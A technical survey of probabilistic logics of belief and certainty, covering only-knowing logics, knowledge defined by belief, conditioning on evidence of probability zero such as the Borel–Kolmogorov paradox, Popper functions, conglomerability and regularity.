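This does not conflict with the existence of an accessible set for sentences. In ∀x K(h ≠ x), the quantifier stands outside the belief operator, so the formula is true only if the agent is certain of h ≠ x for each real number x separately, including the uncountably many that have no name. The set E covers only the certainties that the agent can express in sentences.

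The formula holds if the distribution is discrete, even when x ranges over all real numbers. In each world in the support, α is true for every x, so the universal sentence is true there too. The formula also holds if x ranges over countably many things, even when the distribution is continuous. Each instance of α then fails on a set of probability zero, and countably many such sets together still have probability zero. Feng and colleagues prove this for the objects in OBLc, which are countable. For example, if an agent is certain of each person that Joe is not their father, it is also certain that Joe is nobody's father.

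Feng and colleagues attribute the difference between OBL and OBLc to "differences between continuous and discrete phenomena". This is only half of the explanation, because variables in OBL also range over countably many names. If OBL kept those names but allowed continuous distributions, the formula would still be valid. But a countable range guarantees this only if probability is countably additive, as the whole-number lottery shows.

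### Knowing what one does not believe

An agent has negative introspection if, whenever it lacks a belief, it is certain that it lacks it. In OBL this holds for every degree of belief, provided the agent believes tautologies:

Ktrue ⊃ (¬B(α: r) ⊃ K¬B(α: r))

OBLc lacks this property because it evaluates nested beliefs with one distribution at a time, not because it allows continuous distributions. Both distributions in the earlier rain example can be discrete. If the state contains only one distribution, negative introspection also holds in OBLc, even if that distribution is continuous. Positive introspection holds in both logics for states of any size, so an agent that believes α to degree r is certain that it does.

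Feng and colleagues accept this loss because their rule ensures that every sentence of the form O(α: r) describes exactly one epistemic state. When nested beliefs are evaluated with the whole state, a sentence can describe several. Suppose all an agent believes is "if I am certain that it will rain, it will rain". In OL, two states fit this description. In one, the agent considers every world possible, so it is not certain of rain and the sentence is true in every world. In the other, it considers only the rainy worlds possible, so it is certain of rain and the sentence is true in exactly those worlds. In OBLc, only the state containing all distributions fits, because each distribution, evaluated by itself, gives the sentence probability one.

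OBL avoids the problem by not allowing belief operators inside O. This seems the better choice for a robot that has to decide when to use its sensors. Belle and colleagues value only-knowing because an agent that recognises a gap in its knowledge can act on it, for example by asking a question.

### The laws of certainty

*The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, by Halpern (2013), is a preliminary version of a paper first published in 1991. It identifies the logical laws that certainty obeys when an agent has a single discrete distribution over countably many worlds. All of them follow from four principles, together with ordinary propositional logic and the rule that the agent is certain of every provable sentence:

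- If the agent is certain of α and of "if α, then β", it is certain of β.
- The agent is not certain of a contradiction.
- If the agent is certain of α, it is certain that it is certain of α.
- If the agent is not certain of α, it is certain that it is not certain of α.

Logicians call this system KD45 and often use it as a logic of belief. If we add the principle that whatever the agent is certain of is true, we get S5, a common logic of knowledge.

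Certainty can violate the extra principle that whatever is certain is true. Suppose an agent gives weight 1 to the world HH and weight 0 to TT. The agent is certain that the first toss lands heads, but it is wrong if TT is the actual world. Halpern proves that the worlds where an agent is certain of something false have total probability zero. A sentence with probability one must be true in every world with positive weight. So if every world has positive weight, the agent cannot be certain of anything false, and certainty obeys exactly the laws of S5.

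Even in models where some worlds may have weight zero, the agent is certain that whatever it is certain of is true. More generally, Halpern shows that the agent is certain of a sentence in every such model exactly when the sentence is a theorem of S5, a standard logic of knowledge.

Halpern assumed countably many worlds and a discrete distribution for ease of exposition. A continuous distribution satisfies the same four principles, as long as the language does not allow quantifying into beliefs, because the set E is not empty and is the same in every world. The worlds where the agent is certain of a false sentence are exactly those outside E, so they still have probability zero.

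Halpern also considers agents whose distribution differs from world to world. A world t is accessible from s if the distribution at s gives t positive weight. The weights at s sum to 1, so at least one world is accessible, and the agent cannot be certain of a contradiction. If each world gives itself positive weight, the agent's certainties are always true. Positive introspection holds if accessibility is transitive, meaning that if t is accessible from s, every world accessible from t is also accessible from s.

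Belle and colleagues prove a similar result for OBL. If a sentence has no quantifiers and K is its only belief operator, it is valid in a system they call weak S5 exactly when Ktrue implies it in OBL. Halpern uses "weak S5" as another name for KD45, but KD45 is too strong here because OBL allows the empty epistemic state, in which the agent is certain even of contradictions. The result therefore holds for K45, which is KD45 without the second principle.

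### Belief based on plausibility

Friedman and Halpern generalise probability by letting the plausibility of a set of worlds be an element of any partially ordered set instead of a number. Their basic definition requires only that a set be at least as plausible as each of its subsets. In the simplest case, an agent believes φ if φ is more plausible than its negation. They add conditions that ensure, among other things, that an agent who believes two sentences also believes their conjunction.

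We can represent certainty in this framework by giving a set plausibility 1 if its probability is positive and 0 if its probability is zero. A sentence is then more plausible than its negation exactly when the sentence has probability one.

Friedman and Halpern ask when such beliefs have an accessible set. They define a set of most plausible worlds as one that is more plausible than its complement and has no smaller subset with this property. If such a set exists, it is unique, and the agent believes exactly what is true in every world in it. For certainty under a discrete distribution, the set is the support. Under a continuous distribution no such set exists, because removing any single world from a set of probability one leaves a set of probability one.

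Even with countably many worlds, a set of most plausible worlds may not exist. In an example by Friedman and Halpern, the worlds are w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on. The plausibility of a finite set is the largest index among its worlds, and every infinite set has infinite plausibility. The agent then believes a sentence exactly when it is false in only finitely many worlds. For every j, it believes that the actual world's index is at least j, but no world satisfies all these beliefs.

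An agent may also be unsure which plausibility ordering is right. Friedman and Halpern then require φ to be more plausible than its negation under every ordering the agent considers possible. If each ordering has a set of most plausible worlds, the accessible set is the union of these sets, just as it is the union of supports in OBL.

At least in a language without quantifiers, the laws of belief are the same whether or not an accessible set exists. Friedman and Halpern again obtain KD45 under two natural conditions: the agent gives plausibility only to worlds it considers possible, and it does not consider every set of worlds completely implausible. Any sentence of this language that is true in some model is also true in a finite one, and finite models always have most plausible worlds. They note that this no longer holds for first-order languages. The Barcan formula shows the difference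 for certainty.

### Defining knowledge by certainty

If some worlds have weight zero, an agent can be certain of something without knowing it. *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, by Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), examines whether belief still determines knowledge. They assume that belief obeys KD45, that an agent believes whatever it knows, and that it knows what its beliefs are.

They distinguish three ways in which belief could define knowledge:

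- Explicit definition: the axioms imply that "the agent knows p" is equivalent to some formula that mentions only belief.
- Implicit definition: any two notions of knowledge that satisfy the axioms, with the same beliefs, are equivalent.
- Reduction: adding a definition of knowledge to the laws of belief yields all the laws of knowledge, without adding new laws of belief.

Evert Beth proved in 1953 that explicit and implicit definition are equivalent in first-order logic. Halpern and colleagues show that they are not equivalent for belief and knowledge, where an explicit definition requires both an implicit definition and a reduction. If knowledge obeys S5, belief defines it implicitly but not explicitly.

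Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, proves the same result for degrees of belief. Harsanyi type spaces are models from game theory in which an agent's distribution may vary from world to world, but the agent is always certain of its own degrees of belief. Zhou assumes that knowledge obeys S5, that the agent knows its degrees of belief, and that it is certain of whatever it knows.

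To see why these axioms define knowledge implicitly, suppose two notions of knowledge, knowledge₁ and knowledge₂, both satisfy them. If the agent knows₁ φ, it is certain that it knows₁ φ. It knows₂ its own degrees of belief, so it knows₂ that it has this certainty. The axioms also imply that if an agent is certain that it knows₁ φ, then it does know₁ φ, so φ is true. The agent therefore knows₂ φ. The same argument works with the two notions exchanged, so they are equivalent.

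To show that no formula about degrees of belief can express knowledge, Zhou repeats a two-agent example by Robert Aumann and Aviad Heifetz, which also works with one agent, Ann. The first model has only one world, w, where it is raining and Ann gives w probability one. The second model adds a dry world, where Ann also gives w probability one. In these models, an agent knows whatever is true in every world where it has the same probability distribution as in the actual one. So in the first model, Ann knows in w that it is raining, but in the second she doesn't. Yet every sentence about her degrees of belief has the same truth value in w in both models, because she gives the dry world probability zero.

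The simplest candidate definition of knowledge is true belief. Halpern and colleagues show that this definition reduces knowledge to belief in S4.4, a logic slightly weaker than S5, and in weaker logics of knowledge. It fails for S5 because of negative introspection. An agent that is certain of a falsehood does not know it but is certain of knowing it, so the agent cannot know that it lacks this knowledge. Epistemologists reject the definition anyway, since a lucky guess can be a true belief. Halpern and colleagues conclude that no logic that allows the reduction is a good candidate for the true logic of knowledge.

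Zhou's proof that S5 knowledge cannot be reduced to degrees of belief uses a model without accessible sets. The worlds are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the propositions are the sets with length 0 or 1. At every number x other than 0, the agent gives x probability 1. At 0, the probability of a set is its length, so the agent is certain of every set of length 1.

Let E be the proposition that the actual number is not 0. At each number other than 0, the agent is certain which number is actual, and it knows that it is certain of this. It has this certainty only at that number, so it knows E. The set of numbers where it knows E therefore has length 1, and at 0 the agent is certain that it knows E. The axioms then imply that it knows E at 0. But E is false at 0, and in S5 an agent can know only what is true, so no notion of knowledge that satisfies the axioms can be added to this model.

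At 0, the agent is certain of each of its certainties individually. But 0 is the only number at which it has all of them, and it is certain that the actual number is not 0. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the agent's beliefs have an accessible set in every world, there is exactly one way to add S5 knowledge to the model. An example like Zhou's therefore needs at least one world where the agent's beliefs have no accessible set, so its beliefs in that world cannot form a discrete distribution.

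## What happens when the agent learns something it gave probability zero?

When an agent with a discrete distribution P learns E, conditioning sets the weight of every world where E is false to zero and divides the other weights by P(E), so that they again sum to 1. For example, the agent with the biased coin gives HH, HT, TH and TT the weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. It then learns that toss 1 landed heads, which had probability 0.5. The weight of HH becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, the weight of HT becomes 0.2, and the weights of TH and TT become zero. The agent now believes to degree 0.8 that toss 2 lands heads, up from 0.5.

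Dividing by P(E) works whenever P(E) is positive, which for a discrete distribution means that E is true in at least one world of the support. The new support consists of the worlds in the old support where E is true, so the new distribution is also discrete.

When the agent conditions on evidence E with positive probability, each world's new weight is either zero or its old weight divided by P(E). A world with weight zero therefore stays at zero, however many times the agent updates this way. The same holds for propositions under any distribution, because P(A and E) cannot exceed P(A). Easwaran (2014) points out in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* that a proposition with probability zero can become probable only through evidence that itself had probability zero.

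The ratio formula does not define probabilities conditional on such evidence. If an agent gives weight 1/2 to the world with only heads and 1/2 to the world with only tails, and then sees a head followed by a tail, every conditional probability is 0/0.

### A noisy litmus test

Evidence often favours a proposition without settling it. Belle and colleagues add an operator for noisy observations to OBL, and illustrate it with litmus paper, which turns red in acid. Let a stand for "the solution is acidic". The observation [a: 2, ¬a: 1] is a reading that is twice as likely if the solution is acidic as if it is not. The agent multiplies the weight of each world where a is true by 2 and the weight of every other world by 1. If all it believed beforehand was a, to degree 0.6, the calculation goes as follows:

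| | Weight before | Likelihood | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acidic | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Not acidic | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1 | | 1.6 |

The agent's new degree of belief in acid is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A second reading of the same kind would raise it to 2.4/2.8, or about 0.86. Weights in OBL need not sum to 1, so the agent does not have to rescale them. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects the degree of belief, so likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 would give the same result. With likelihoods of 1 and 0, the rule becomes ordinary conditioning on a.

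Belle and colleagues also apply the test to an agent that knows only tautologies. According to their formula, if this agent believes "not acidic" to degree x after the reading, it believes "acidic" to degree 2(1 − x). These degrees add up to 2 − x, which is more than 1 unless x = 1. The formula is valid in their logic only because no x satisfies its condition. The agent's epistemic state contains distributions with every possible probability for acid, both before and after the reading, so the agent never has a degree of belief about acid. For a single distribution that gives "not acidic" probability x *before* the reading, the correct new probability of acid is 2(1 − x)/(2 − x), which is again 0.75 when x = 0.4.

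### When no weight is left

If a reading has likelihood zero in every world in the support, multiplying the weights by the likelihoods makes every weight zero. In OBL, if this happens to even one distribution in the epistemic state, the agent has no degree of belief in anything, including tautologies.

This causes trouble even for an agent that has made no mistake. If an agent knows only tautologies, its state includes distributions with all their weight on worlds where the solution is not acidic. A positive result from a conclusive test for acid, with likelihood 1 if the solution is acidic and 0 if it is not, reduces these distributions to zero. The agent had no opinion about whether the solution was acidic and should now be certain that it is, but instead it stops believing even that everything is identical to itself.

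PS, the logic of Liu and colleagues, fixes this. For each distribution in the state, it averages the likelihood of the agent's actions and readings so far over the possible worlds, and it ignores the distribution if this average, η, is zero or infinite. (The average can be infinite because likelihoods of continuous readings are densities, which can be arbitrarily large.) The ignorant agent would then ignore the distributions that excluded acid, and all the others would make it certain of acid.

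But if η is zero for every distribution in the state, no distributions are left, and the agent believes every sentence to every degree. So when an agent observes something it gave probability zero, it ends up believing nothing under OBL and everything under PS, and neither response is reasonable.

### An exact reading of a continuous quantity

When an agent with a discrete distribution conditions on what it learns, it gets 0/0 only if it was certain of something false. If the quantity is continuous, any exact reading can lead to 0/0. For example, if a robot spreads its belief about its distance h from the wall evenly between 10 and 11, and a perfect sensor reports 10.3, the robot has learned something it gave probability zero.

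Yet some conditional probabilities seem obvious. If a fair coin has nothing to do with the robot's position, the probability of heads given h = 10.3 should be 1/2.

Statisticians get such answers from densities. Suppose the agent is uncertain about two quantities, h and v, and f(h, v) is their joint density, so that the probability of any region is the integral of f over it. The density of v given h = c is then

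f(v | h = c) = f(c, v) ÷ (integral of f(c, v′) over all values v′)

For example, let h and v both lie between 0 and 1, with density f(h, v) = h + v. The probability that v exceeds 1/2 is 0.625. Given h = 0, the density of v is v ÷ 1/2 = 2v, and the probability rises to 0.75. To check this, suppose the agent learns only that h is less than some small number ε. This evidence has positive probability, so the ratio formula applies, and the resulting probability approaches 0.75 as ε shrinks.

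Andrei Kolmogorov gave a more general rule that does not require densities. For every proposition A and every measurable set B of readings, the conditional probabilities must satisfy

integral of P(A | h) over the readings in B = P(A and h is in B)

where the integral weights each reading by the agent's distribution for h. This rule constrains averages, so it does not determine the answer for any single reading of probability zero. We could set P(A | h = 10.3) to any number between 0 and 1 without affecting a single integral. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, notes that if some continuous density generates the agent's distribution, there is only one, and we can use it to choose among the permitted answers. Easwaran knows of no comparable principle for distributions that lack such a density.

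### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Even with the continuous density, the answer still depends on which quantity the agent conditions on. Suppose a point is chosen at random from the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth, with equal probabilities for equal areas. The agent learns that the point lies on the circle C formed by the meridians at longitudes 0° and 180°. How probable is it that the point is within 30° of the North or South Pole?

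Suppose the agent thinks of C in terms of longitude. The strip of surface between two neighbouring meridians is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, so most of its area is far from the poles. The share of its area between latitudes y₁ and y₂ is (sin y₂ − sin y₁)/2. The two ends beyond 60° north and south therefore make up 2 × (1 − 0.866)/2, or about 0.13, of the strip's area.

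But C is also the equator of another coordinate system, whose poles lie on the ordinary equator at 90° east and 90° west. A thin band around an equator has nearly the same width all the way round, so the point is equally likely to be anywhere on C. The parts of C within 30° of the ordinary poles make up a third of its length, so the answer is now 1/3.

A third system has its poles where C crosses the ordinary equator. C again consists of two meridians, but the strips around them are now widest at the ordinary poles, so the answer is sin 30° = 1/2.

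| How the agent describes C | Where the strip around C is widest | Probability of being within 30° of an ordinary pole |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary meridians | At the ordinary equator | 0.13 |
| The equator of the second system | Same width everywhere | 0.33 |
| Two meridians of the third system | At the ordinary poles | 0.50 |

C is the same set of points in each row. Joseph Bertrand had noticed the problem by 1889, and it is now named after Émile Borel, who worked on it later, and Kolmogorov.

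The same problem arises without a sphere. Easwaran mentions a version from a textbook by Patrick Billingsley, in which X and Y are independent and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent learns that X and Y are equal. The probability that X lies between −1/2 and 1/2 is then 0.52 if the agent conditions on the difference X − Y being 0, but 0.22 if it conditions on the ratio X/Y being 1. The answers differ because the points where the difference is nearly 0 form a strip of constant width, while the points where the ratio is nearly 1 form a wedge that widens with distance from the origin. Conditioning on the ratio therefore gives more weight to values of X far from 0.

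Evidence with positive probability cannot produce this paradox. P(A and E)/P(E) depends only on which worlds belong to A and E, so two descriptions of the same set always give the same answer. If one instrument reports that the point is within one degree of longitude of C, and another reports that it is within one degree of latitude of C in the second system, conditioning on each report separately gives different answers because the reports are true in different sets of worlds.

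The ratio formula applies only to evidence with positive probability, so an agent with a discrete distribution never faces the paradox, though the modeller may. Suppose we approximate the even spread over the sphere by a fine grid of latitudes and longitudes, with weights that match the areas around the grid points. If C is one of the grid's meridians, conditioning on C gives about 0.13. A grid of the same kind built around the poles of the third system gives about 0.5. Both grids give nearly correct probabilities for ordinary regions such as countries and oceans, so those probabilities give no reason to prefer either grid.

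### A robot reads its sonar

In PS, the modeller specifies the likelihood of each reading in each world, which determines how the agent should use the reading. After its noisy move, the robot in Liu and colleagues' example believes to degree 0.6844 that it is within 9 units of the wall. It then gets a reading of 8 from its sonar, whose readings are normally distributed around the true distance with variance 0.25.

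The logic multiplies the density of each combination of starting point and movement by the likelihood of that reading, as it does with the weights in the litmus test. The total, η, is about 0.3145. Combinations that leave the robot within 9 units of the wall contribute about 0.3075, so the robot's new degree of belief that it is within 9 units is 0.3075/0.3145, which is 0.9778 when computed from the unrounded values.

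A reading of exactly 8 had probability zero, but its likelihood is positive and finite, so the robot never has to divide zero by zero. The result would be the same if the sonar reported the echo's travel time instead of the distance, because this would multiply the reading's likelihood by the same factor in every world, and the factor cancels in the division. But replacing X − Y by X/Y does more than rescale the reading, because it groups the possible pairs of values differently.

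The noise is essential when the robot's distribution for the distance is continuous. For a perfect sensor, a modeller might set the likelihood of a reading to 1 in worlds where it equals the true distance and 0 in all others. η is then the probability of that exact distance, which is zero under a continuous distribution. PS excludes the distribution, and a robot with no other distributions believes everything. With a discrete distribution, the same sensor works as long as it reports a distance that has positive probability.

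### Taking conditional probability as basic

Some philosophers conclude that the ratio formula should not define conditional probability. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that people had the concept long before mathematicians wrote down the formula, so the formula is an analysis that can be wrong. For example, if a dart with an infinitely fine point lands somewhere between 0 and 1, with the probability spread evenly, then the probability that it lands on 1/4, given that it lands on either 1/4 or 3/4, is surely 1/2, but the formula gives 0/0. Hájek considers it even more basic that any proposition that could be true has probability 1 given itself.

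A modeller cannot avoid the problem by choosing a better distribution. Hájek proves that any assignment of probabilities to an uncountable algebra of propositions over uncountably many worlds must give uncountably many of those propositions zero probability, an infinitely small probability, a vague probability or none at all.

Hájek argues that Kolmogorov's more general method confirms our intuitions about these questions, in answer to the possible objection that the questions have no answers and that intuitions about infinity are unreliable. The method does confirm the intuition in Hájek's own example, a point on the equator that has to be in either the western or the eastern hemisphere, because all three ways of describing a great circle give each half of it probability 1/2. But the method does not always confirm a single answer, as the question about the poles shows, so this defence covers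 only some of the intuitions.

Hájek also thinks that an agent that has learned that a die landed odd should still give "even" probability 1 given "even". Easwaran disagrees, because nobody needs probabilities conditional on something the agent has ruled out. An agent that discovers it was wrong must withdraw a belief before it can update on the new evidence. If an agent with a discrete distribution has ruled out the worlds of weight zero, the ratio formula covers every case it needs. If it still regards those worlds as possible, its weights do not determine how it should respond to all the evidence it might receive.

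In 1955 Karl Popper proposed axioms for conditional probability that do not define it as a ratio. A Popper function assigns a number P(A | B) to every pair of propositions, and the unconditional probability of A is its probability given a tautology. The central axiom is

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

By the multiplication rule, P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C). When P(B | C) is positive, dividing by it gives the ratio formula. When it is zero, both sides are zero whatever the value of P(A | B and C), so the agent's unconditional probabilities do not determine that value.

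Under Popper's axioms, everything has probability 1 given a contradiction, including the contradiction's negation. In 1976, Bas van Fraassen called a proposition abnormal if everything has probability 1 given it, and he gave a version of the theory for sets of worlds. In 1995 he used Popper functions to distinguish full belief from probability 1. A core is a set of worlds such that, given that the actual world is either in some nonempty part of the core or in some set outside it, the actual world is in the core with probability 1. An agent fully believes what is true throughout a core. If the robot gives any two distances between 10 and 11 equal probability, conditional on the true distance being one of them, no core can include 10.5 but exclude 10.3. The robot gives "the distance is not 10.3" probability 1 without fully believing it.

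Some Popper functions work like a list of fallback distributions. When the agent learns E, it takes the first distribution in the list that gives E positive probability and conditions it on E. For example, the agent that expected only heads or only tails might have a second distribution that gives weight 1/2 to each of the two series in which heads and tails alternate. After a head and a tail, it switches to this distribution and becomes certain that the next toss will land heads. According to Easwaran, John Kemeny proved that every Popper function has this form for a language with finitely many atomic sentences, and Wolfgang Spohn proved a similar result for countably additive Popper functions on sets.

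A list of countably many discrete distributions still leaves out most of an uncountable set of worlds, but a longer list can cover them all. The axiom of choice lets us order the worlds so that every nonempty set of them has a first member. If the agent learns a proposition E that had positive probability, it updates by the ratio formula. If E had probability zero, the agent becomes certain of the first world where E is true. This rule satisfies Popper's central axiom, covers every proposition that is true in some world, and always leaves the agent with a discrete distribution.

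The rule shows that discrete distributions and zero-probability evidence are logically compatible, but it is a poor way to learn. Learning a single thing it gave probability zero makes the agent certain of every detail of the world, and the axiom guarantees that a suitable order exists but doesn't specify one.

### Conditional probability relative to a question

Easwaran prefers to keep Kolmogorov's approach and accept that conditional probability depends on three things: the proposition whose probability we want, the evidence, and a partition that contains the evidence. A partition is a set of propositions exactly one of which is true, such as the possible answers to a question. "What is the longitude?" and "What is the latitude in the second system?" are different questions, so learning C as an answer to one can have a different effect from learning it as an answer to the other.

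Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1986 that a statistician who learns that two quantities are equal has to form an opinion from that information without being given a partition. Easwaran replies that an experiment determines what its possible results are, and compares the sphere with a puzzle about three prisoners. A guard will execute two of them. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. If prisoner 3 conditions on "prisoner 1 will die", the probability that prisoner 3 survives rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But the possible answers were "the guard names prisoner 1" and "the guard names prisoner 2". If the guard chooses at random when both will die, conditioning on "the guard names prisoner 1" leaves the probability at 1/3.

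The comparison with the prisoners helps only partly. "Prisoner 1 will die" and "the guard names prisoner 1" are true in different sets of worlds, so the ratio formula can distinguish them once the model includes the guard's answer. On the sphere, learning the same set of worlds has different effects depending on the question it answers. A modeller could add the measuring instrument to the model and treat "the longitude meter reads 0° or 180°" as a separate proposition. But if the meter is exact, that proposition also has probability zero, and the modeller still needs to state how readings relate to positions.

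Easwaran argues that, despite this dependence on a partition, the agent always has a conditional probability to use. If an agent's language has countably many sentences, we can number them and assign each world a real number whose nth binary digit records whether sentence n is true in that world. The agent's distribution over worlds can then be treated as a distribution over real numbers, and a standard theorem guarantees that Kolmogorov's conditional probabilities exist for such distributions.

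Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, concludes that probabilities conditional on propositions of probability zero are mostly more trouble than they are worth. This seems right for real instruments, because a display with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many possible readings, and the agent can give each a positive probability even if its distribution over worlds is continuous.

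### Conglomerability

If the agent gives every great circle the even conditional distribution, however it describes the circle, then it knows in advance that learning which pair of opposite meridians the point lies on will raise its degree of belief that the point is within 30° of a pole. The unconditional probability is 0.13, but the probability given any such pair is 1/3.

This violates a principle called conglomerability. A distribution is conglomerable in a partition if the unconditional probability of every proposition A lies within the range of its probabilities given the members of the partition:

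smallest P(A | Eᵢ) ≤ P(A) ≤ largest P(A | Eᵢ)

(If there is no smallest or largest value, the greatest lower bound or least upper bound takes its place.)

An agent that violates the principle can lose money for certain. Suppose it sells a ticket that pays $1 if the point is within 30° of a pole, at its fair price of about 13 cents. It then learns which pair of meridians the point lies on and buys the ticket back at the new fair price, about 33 cents. It loses about 20 cents whichever pair it learns. Easwaran reports that Michael Rescorla proved a general version of this argument, and that agents whose conditional probabilities are conglomerable are safe from such bets.

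Violations of conglomerability are easy to find without countable additivity. Let two independent whole-number lotteries produce the numbers m and n. Given any value of m, only finitely many values of n are smaller, so the agent is certain that n is at least as large as m. Given any value of n, it is likewise certain that m is larger. Whatever probability the agent gives to "m is larger" before it learns anything, it therefore violates conglomerability in the partition by m, the partition by n, or both. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 1984 that any distribution that is finitely but not countably additive violates conglomerability in some countable partition.

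They later extended the result to larger families. If a distribution is countably additive but not additive over some uncountable family, its conditional probabilities violate conglomerability in some partition no larger than that family. The theorem assumes that P(A | E) has one value for each A and E, as in Popper's theory. It also assumes that enough sets are measurable and that the size of the family is not one of certain very large infinite numbers. Easwaran avoids the conclusion by letting P(A | E) change with the partition. A countably additive distribution can then be conglomerable in each partition separately. For example, the agent can use 0.13 when C is treated as a pair of ordinary meridians and 1/3 when C is treated as an equator.

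Discrete distributions escape the theorem because they are completely additive. In any partition, the members with positive probability, E₁, E₂, …, have probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1, and

P(A) = p₁P(A | E₁) + p₂P(A | E₂) + …

P(A) is therefore a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, so it cannot lie outside their range. The other members of the partition have probability zero, and if the agent also has probabilities conditional on these, they can only widen the range. So an agent with a discrete distribution can keep single-valued conditional probabilities and still never know in advance that the answer to a question will raise its degree of belief in A.

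In *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2023) take up the objection that the reasons for countable additivity also support complete additivity. Someone who thinks conditional probabilities should be both single-valued and conglomerable could accept this and give up continuous distributions.

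## Can an agent that gives almost every world zero keep an open mind and learn?

Many philosophers hold that a rational agent gives positive probability to everything possible, a demand they call regularity. If regularity requires positive weight on every possible world, no agent with real-valued probabilities over uncountably many worlds can meet it, by the counting argument. But an agent's beliefs attach to sentences, and there are only countably many sentences.

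### The case for regularity

The best-known argument against giving a possibility zero probability is that conditioning on evidence of positive probability can never raise it above zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the Moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise you would have to remain unconvinced even if astronauts brought some of the cheese home. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". David Lewis, whom Tang quotes in *Regularity Reformulated*, compared a violation to "a firm resolve to never change your mind no matter what".

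Another argument is that possible propositions should get a higher degree of belief than impossible ones. An endless run of heads could happen, while a toss that lands both heads and tails could not, so it seems wrong to give both the same degree of belief. One can reply that an agent need not express every difference between two propositions in a single number. An agent with a Popper function can give both probability zero, but still give the run of heads probability one given that one of the two is true.

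In 1955 Abner Shimony used a betting argument against giving probability one to a claim that could be false. An agent that gives A probability one should accept a bet that wins nothing if A is true and loses money if A is false. If A could be false, the agent may lose and cannot win. Tang objects that the agent risks a loss only if A could be false when the agent has made the bet. For example, you might never have existed, but you cannot lose a bet on your own existence. Tang's revised rule lets an agent give A probability one only if we can tell without experience that the agent could not do so while A was false. The rule allows you to be certain that you exist, but not that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE.

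Even this version does not allow an agent to be certain that an infinitely fine dart will miss a particular point. Tang admits the problem and suggests that real certainty may require more than probability one.

The demand also depends on what "possible" means. Shimony meant logical possibility, and Lewis meant the ways things could really have been. Robert Stalnaker meant whatever is compatible with what the agent knows. Alan Hájek, who does not accept the demand, states it in terms of what is compatible with the agent's beliefs. On Hájek's reading, an agent with a discrete distribution can easily defend itself by saying that it has ruled out the worlds of weight zero. But as Tang notes, if a proposition stops being possible as soon as the agent is certain that it is false, nobody can violate the demand.

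### Regularity for sentences

The propositions that a countable language can express form a countable field, which is a countable collection of sets of worlds that contains the complement of each member and the union of any two. Pruss (2019), in *Regularity*, proves that this is few enough:

For any countable field of propositions, some discrete distribution gives every non-empty member positive probability.

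To prove it, list the non-empty members as U₁, U₂, U₃, … and choose a world wₙ from each Uₙ. Give wₙ weight 1/2ⁿ, adding the weights if the same world is chosen more than once. (If the list is finite, divide the weights by their total.) The weights sum to 1, and each Uₙ has probability at least 1/2ⁿ because it contains wₙ. The published proof gives 2n as an example of the weights, a misprint for 2⁻ⁿ, and uses a weak form of the axiom of choice to pick the worlds.

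For coin tosses, we can use a rule to choose which worlds get positive probability. The series with only tails gets 1/2, and the series whose last head falls on toss n share 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ equally. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these, so each gets 1/4ⁿ. For example, HTTT… gets 1/4, and HHTTT… and THTTT… get 1/16 each. Any finite pattern followed by endless tails is one of these series, so every finite pattern has positive probability. We call an agent with this distribution the finite-heads agent.

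The finite-heads agent is certain that heads will eventually stop. In a language without quantifiers, no sentence expresses this, so the agent is certain only of tautologies. A richer language could express "after every toss, some later toss lands heads", which is true in uncountably many worlds, but the agent gives it probability zero. Pruss's construction for the richer language would include a world where this sentence is true, such as HTHTHT….

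The same thing can happen to the new distribution. Let S be the support of any discrete distribution over uncountably many worlds. The proposition that the actual world lies outside S is possible but has probability zero. If the agent gains a word that lets it express this proposition, its distribution is no longer regular. Another discrete distribution is regular for the larger language, but the agent cannot reach it by conditioning. Regularity for sentences is therefore a weaker kind of open-mindedness than it appears, because it is guaranteed only while the agent's vocabulary stays the same.

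A distribution can be regular, giving every satisfiable sentence positive probability, without being discrete. The fair-coin distribution is regular for a language without quantifiers, since every finite pattern of heads and tails has positive probability. It is not regular for a language with quantifiers, because "every toss lands heads" is true in exactly one world, which has probability zero. More generally, a regular agent must give positive probability to every world that some sentence singles out, but it can use a small part of its total probability to do so. If it gives 1 per cent to a distribution of Pruss's kind and 99 per cent to the fair-coin distribution, every satisfiable sentence has positive probability and most of the distribution is still continuous.

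### A model for every sentence

Hutter and colleagues proved a related result in 2012 for higher-order logic, in which sentences can quantify over functions and properties as well as individuals. They connect regularity with a principle of the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero will not happen if we single it out in advance. It follows that possible events need positive probability.

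Their worlds are interpretations of the language, and some contain things that have no name. An interpretation is *separating* if, whenever two functions that the language can describe differ, they differ at some argument that the language can also describe. Theorem 40 states that, for a countable language, some distribution satisfies the Gaifman condition (explained below) and gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some separating interpretation.

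The construction lists the sentences that have separating models and assigns mass 1/(i(i + 1)) to one such model for sentence i. The masses (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on) add up to 1, because each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and so the first n add up to 1 − 1/(n + 1). They shrink far more slowly than Pruss's weights. Sentence 100 has a probability of at least 1/10,100, while Pruss's proof guarantees only 1/2¹⁰⁰.

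The support of this distribution is dense, which means that every sentence with a separating model is true in at least one world in the support. Similarly, the fractions are dense among the real numbers because every interval contains some, even though they are countable and leave out most real numbers.

The Gaifman condition, named after Haim Gaifman, connects "everything" with the things that have names:

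P(everything is F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(the first n named things are F)

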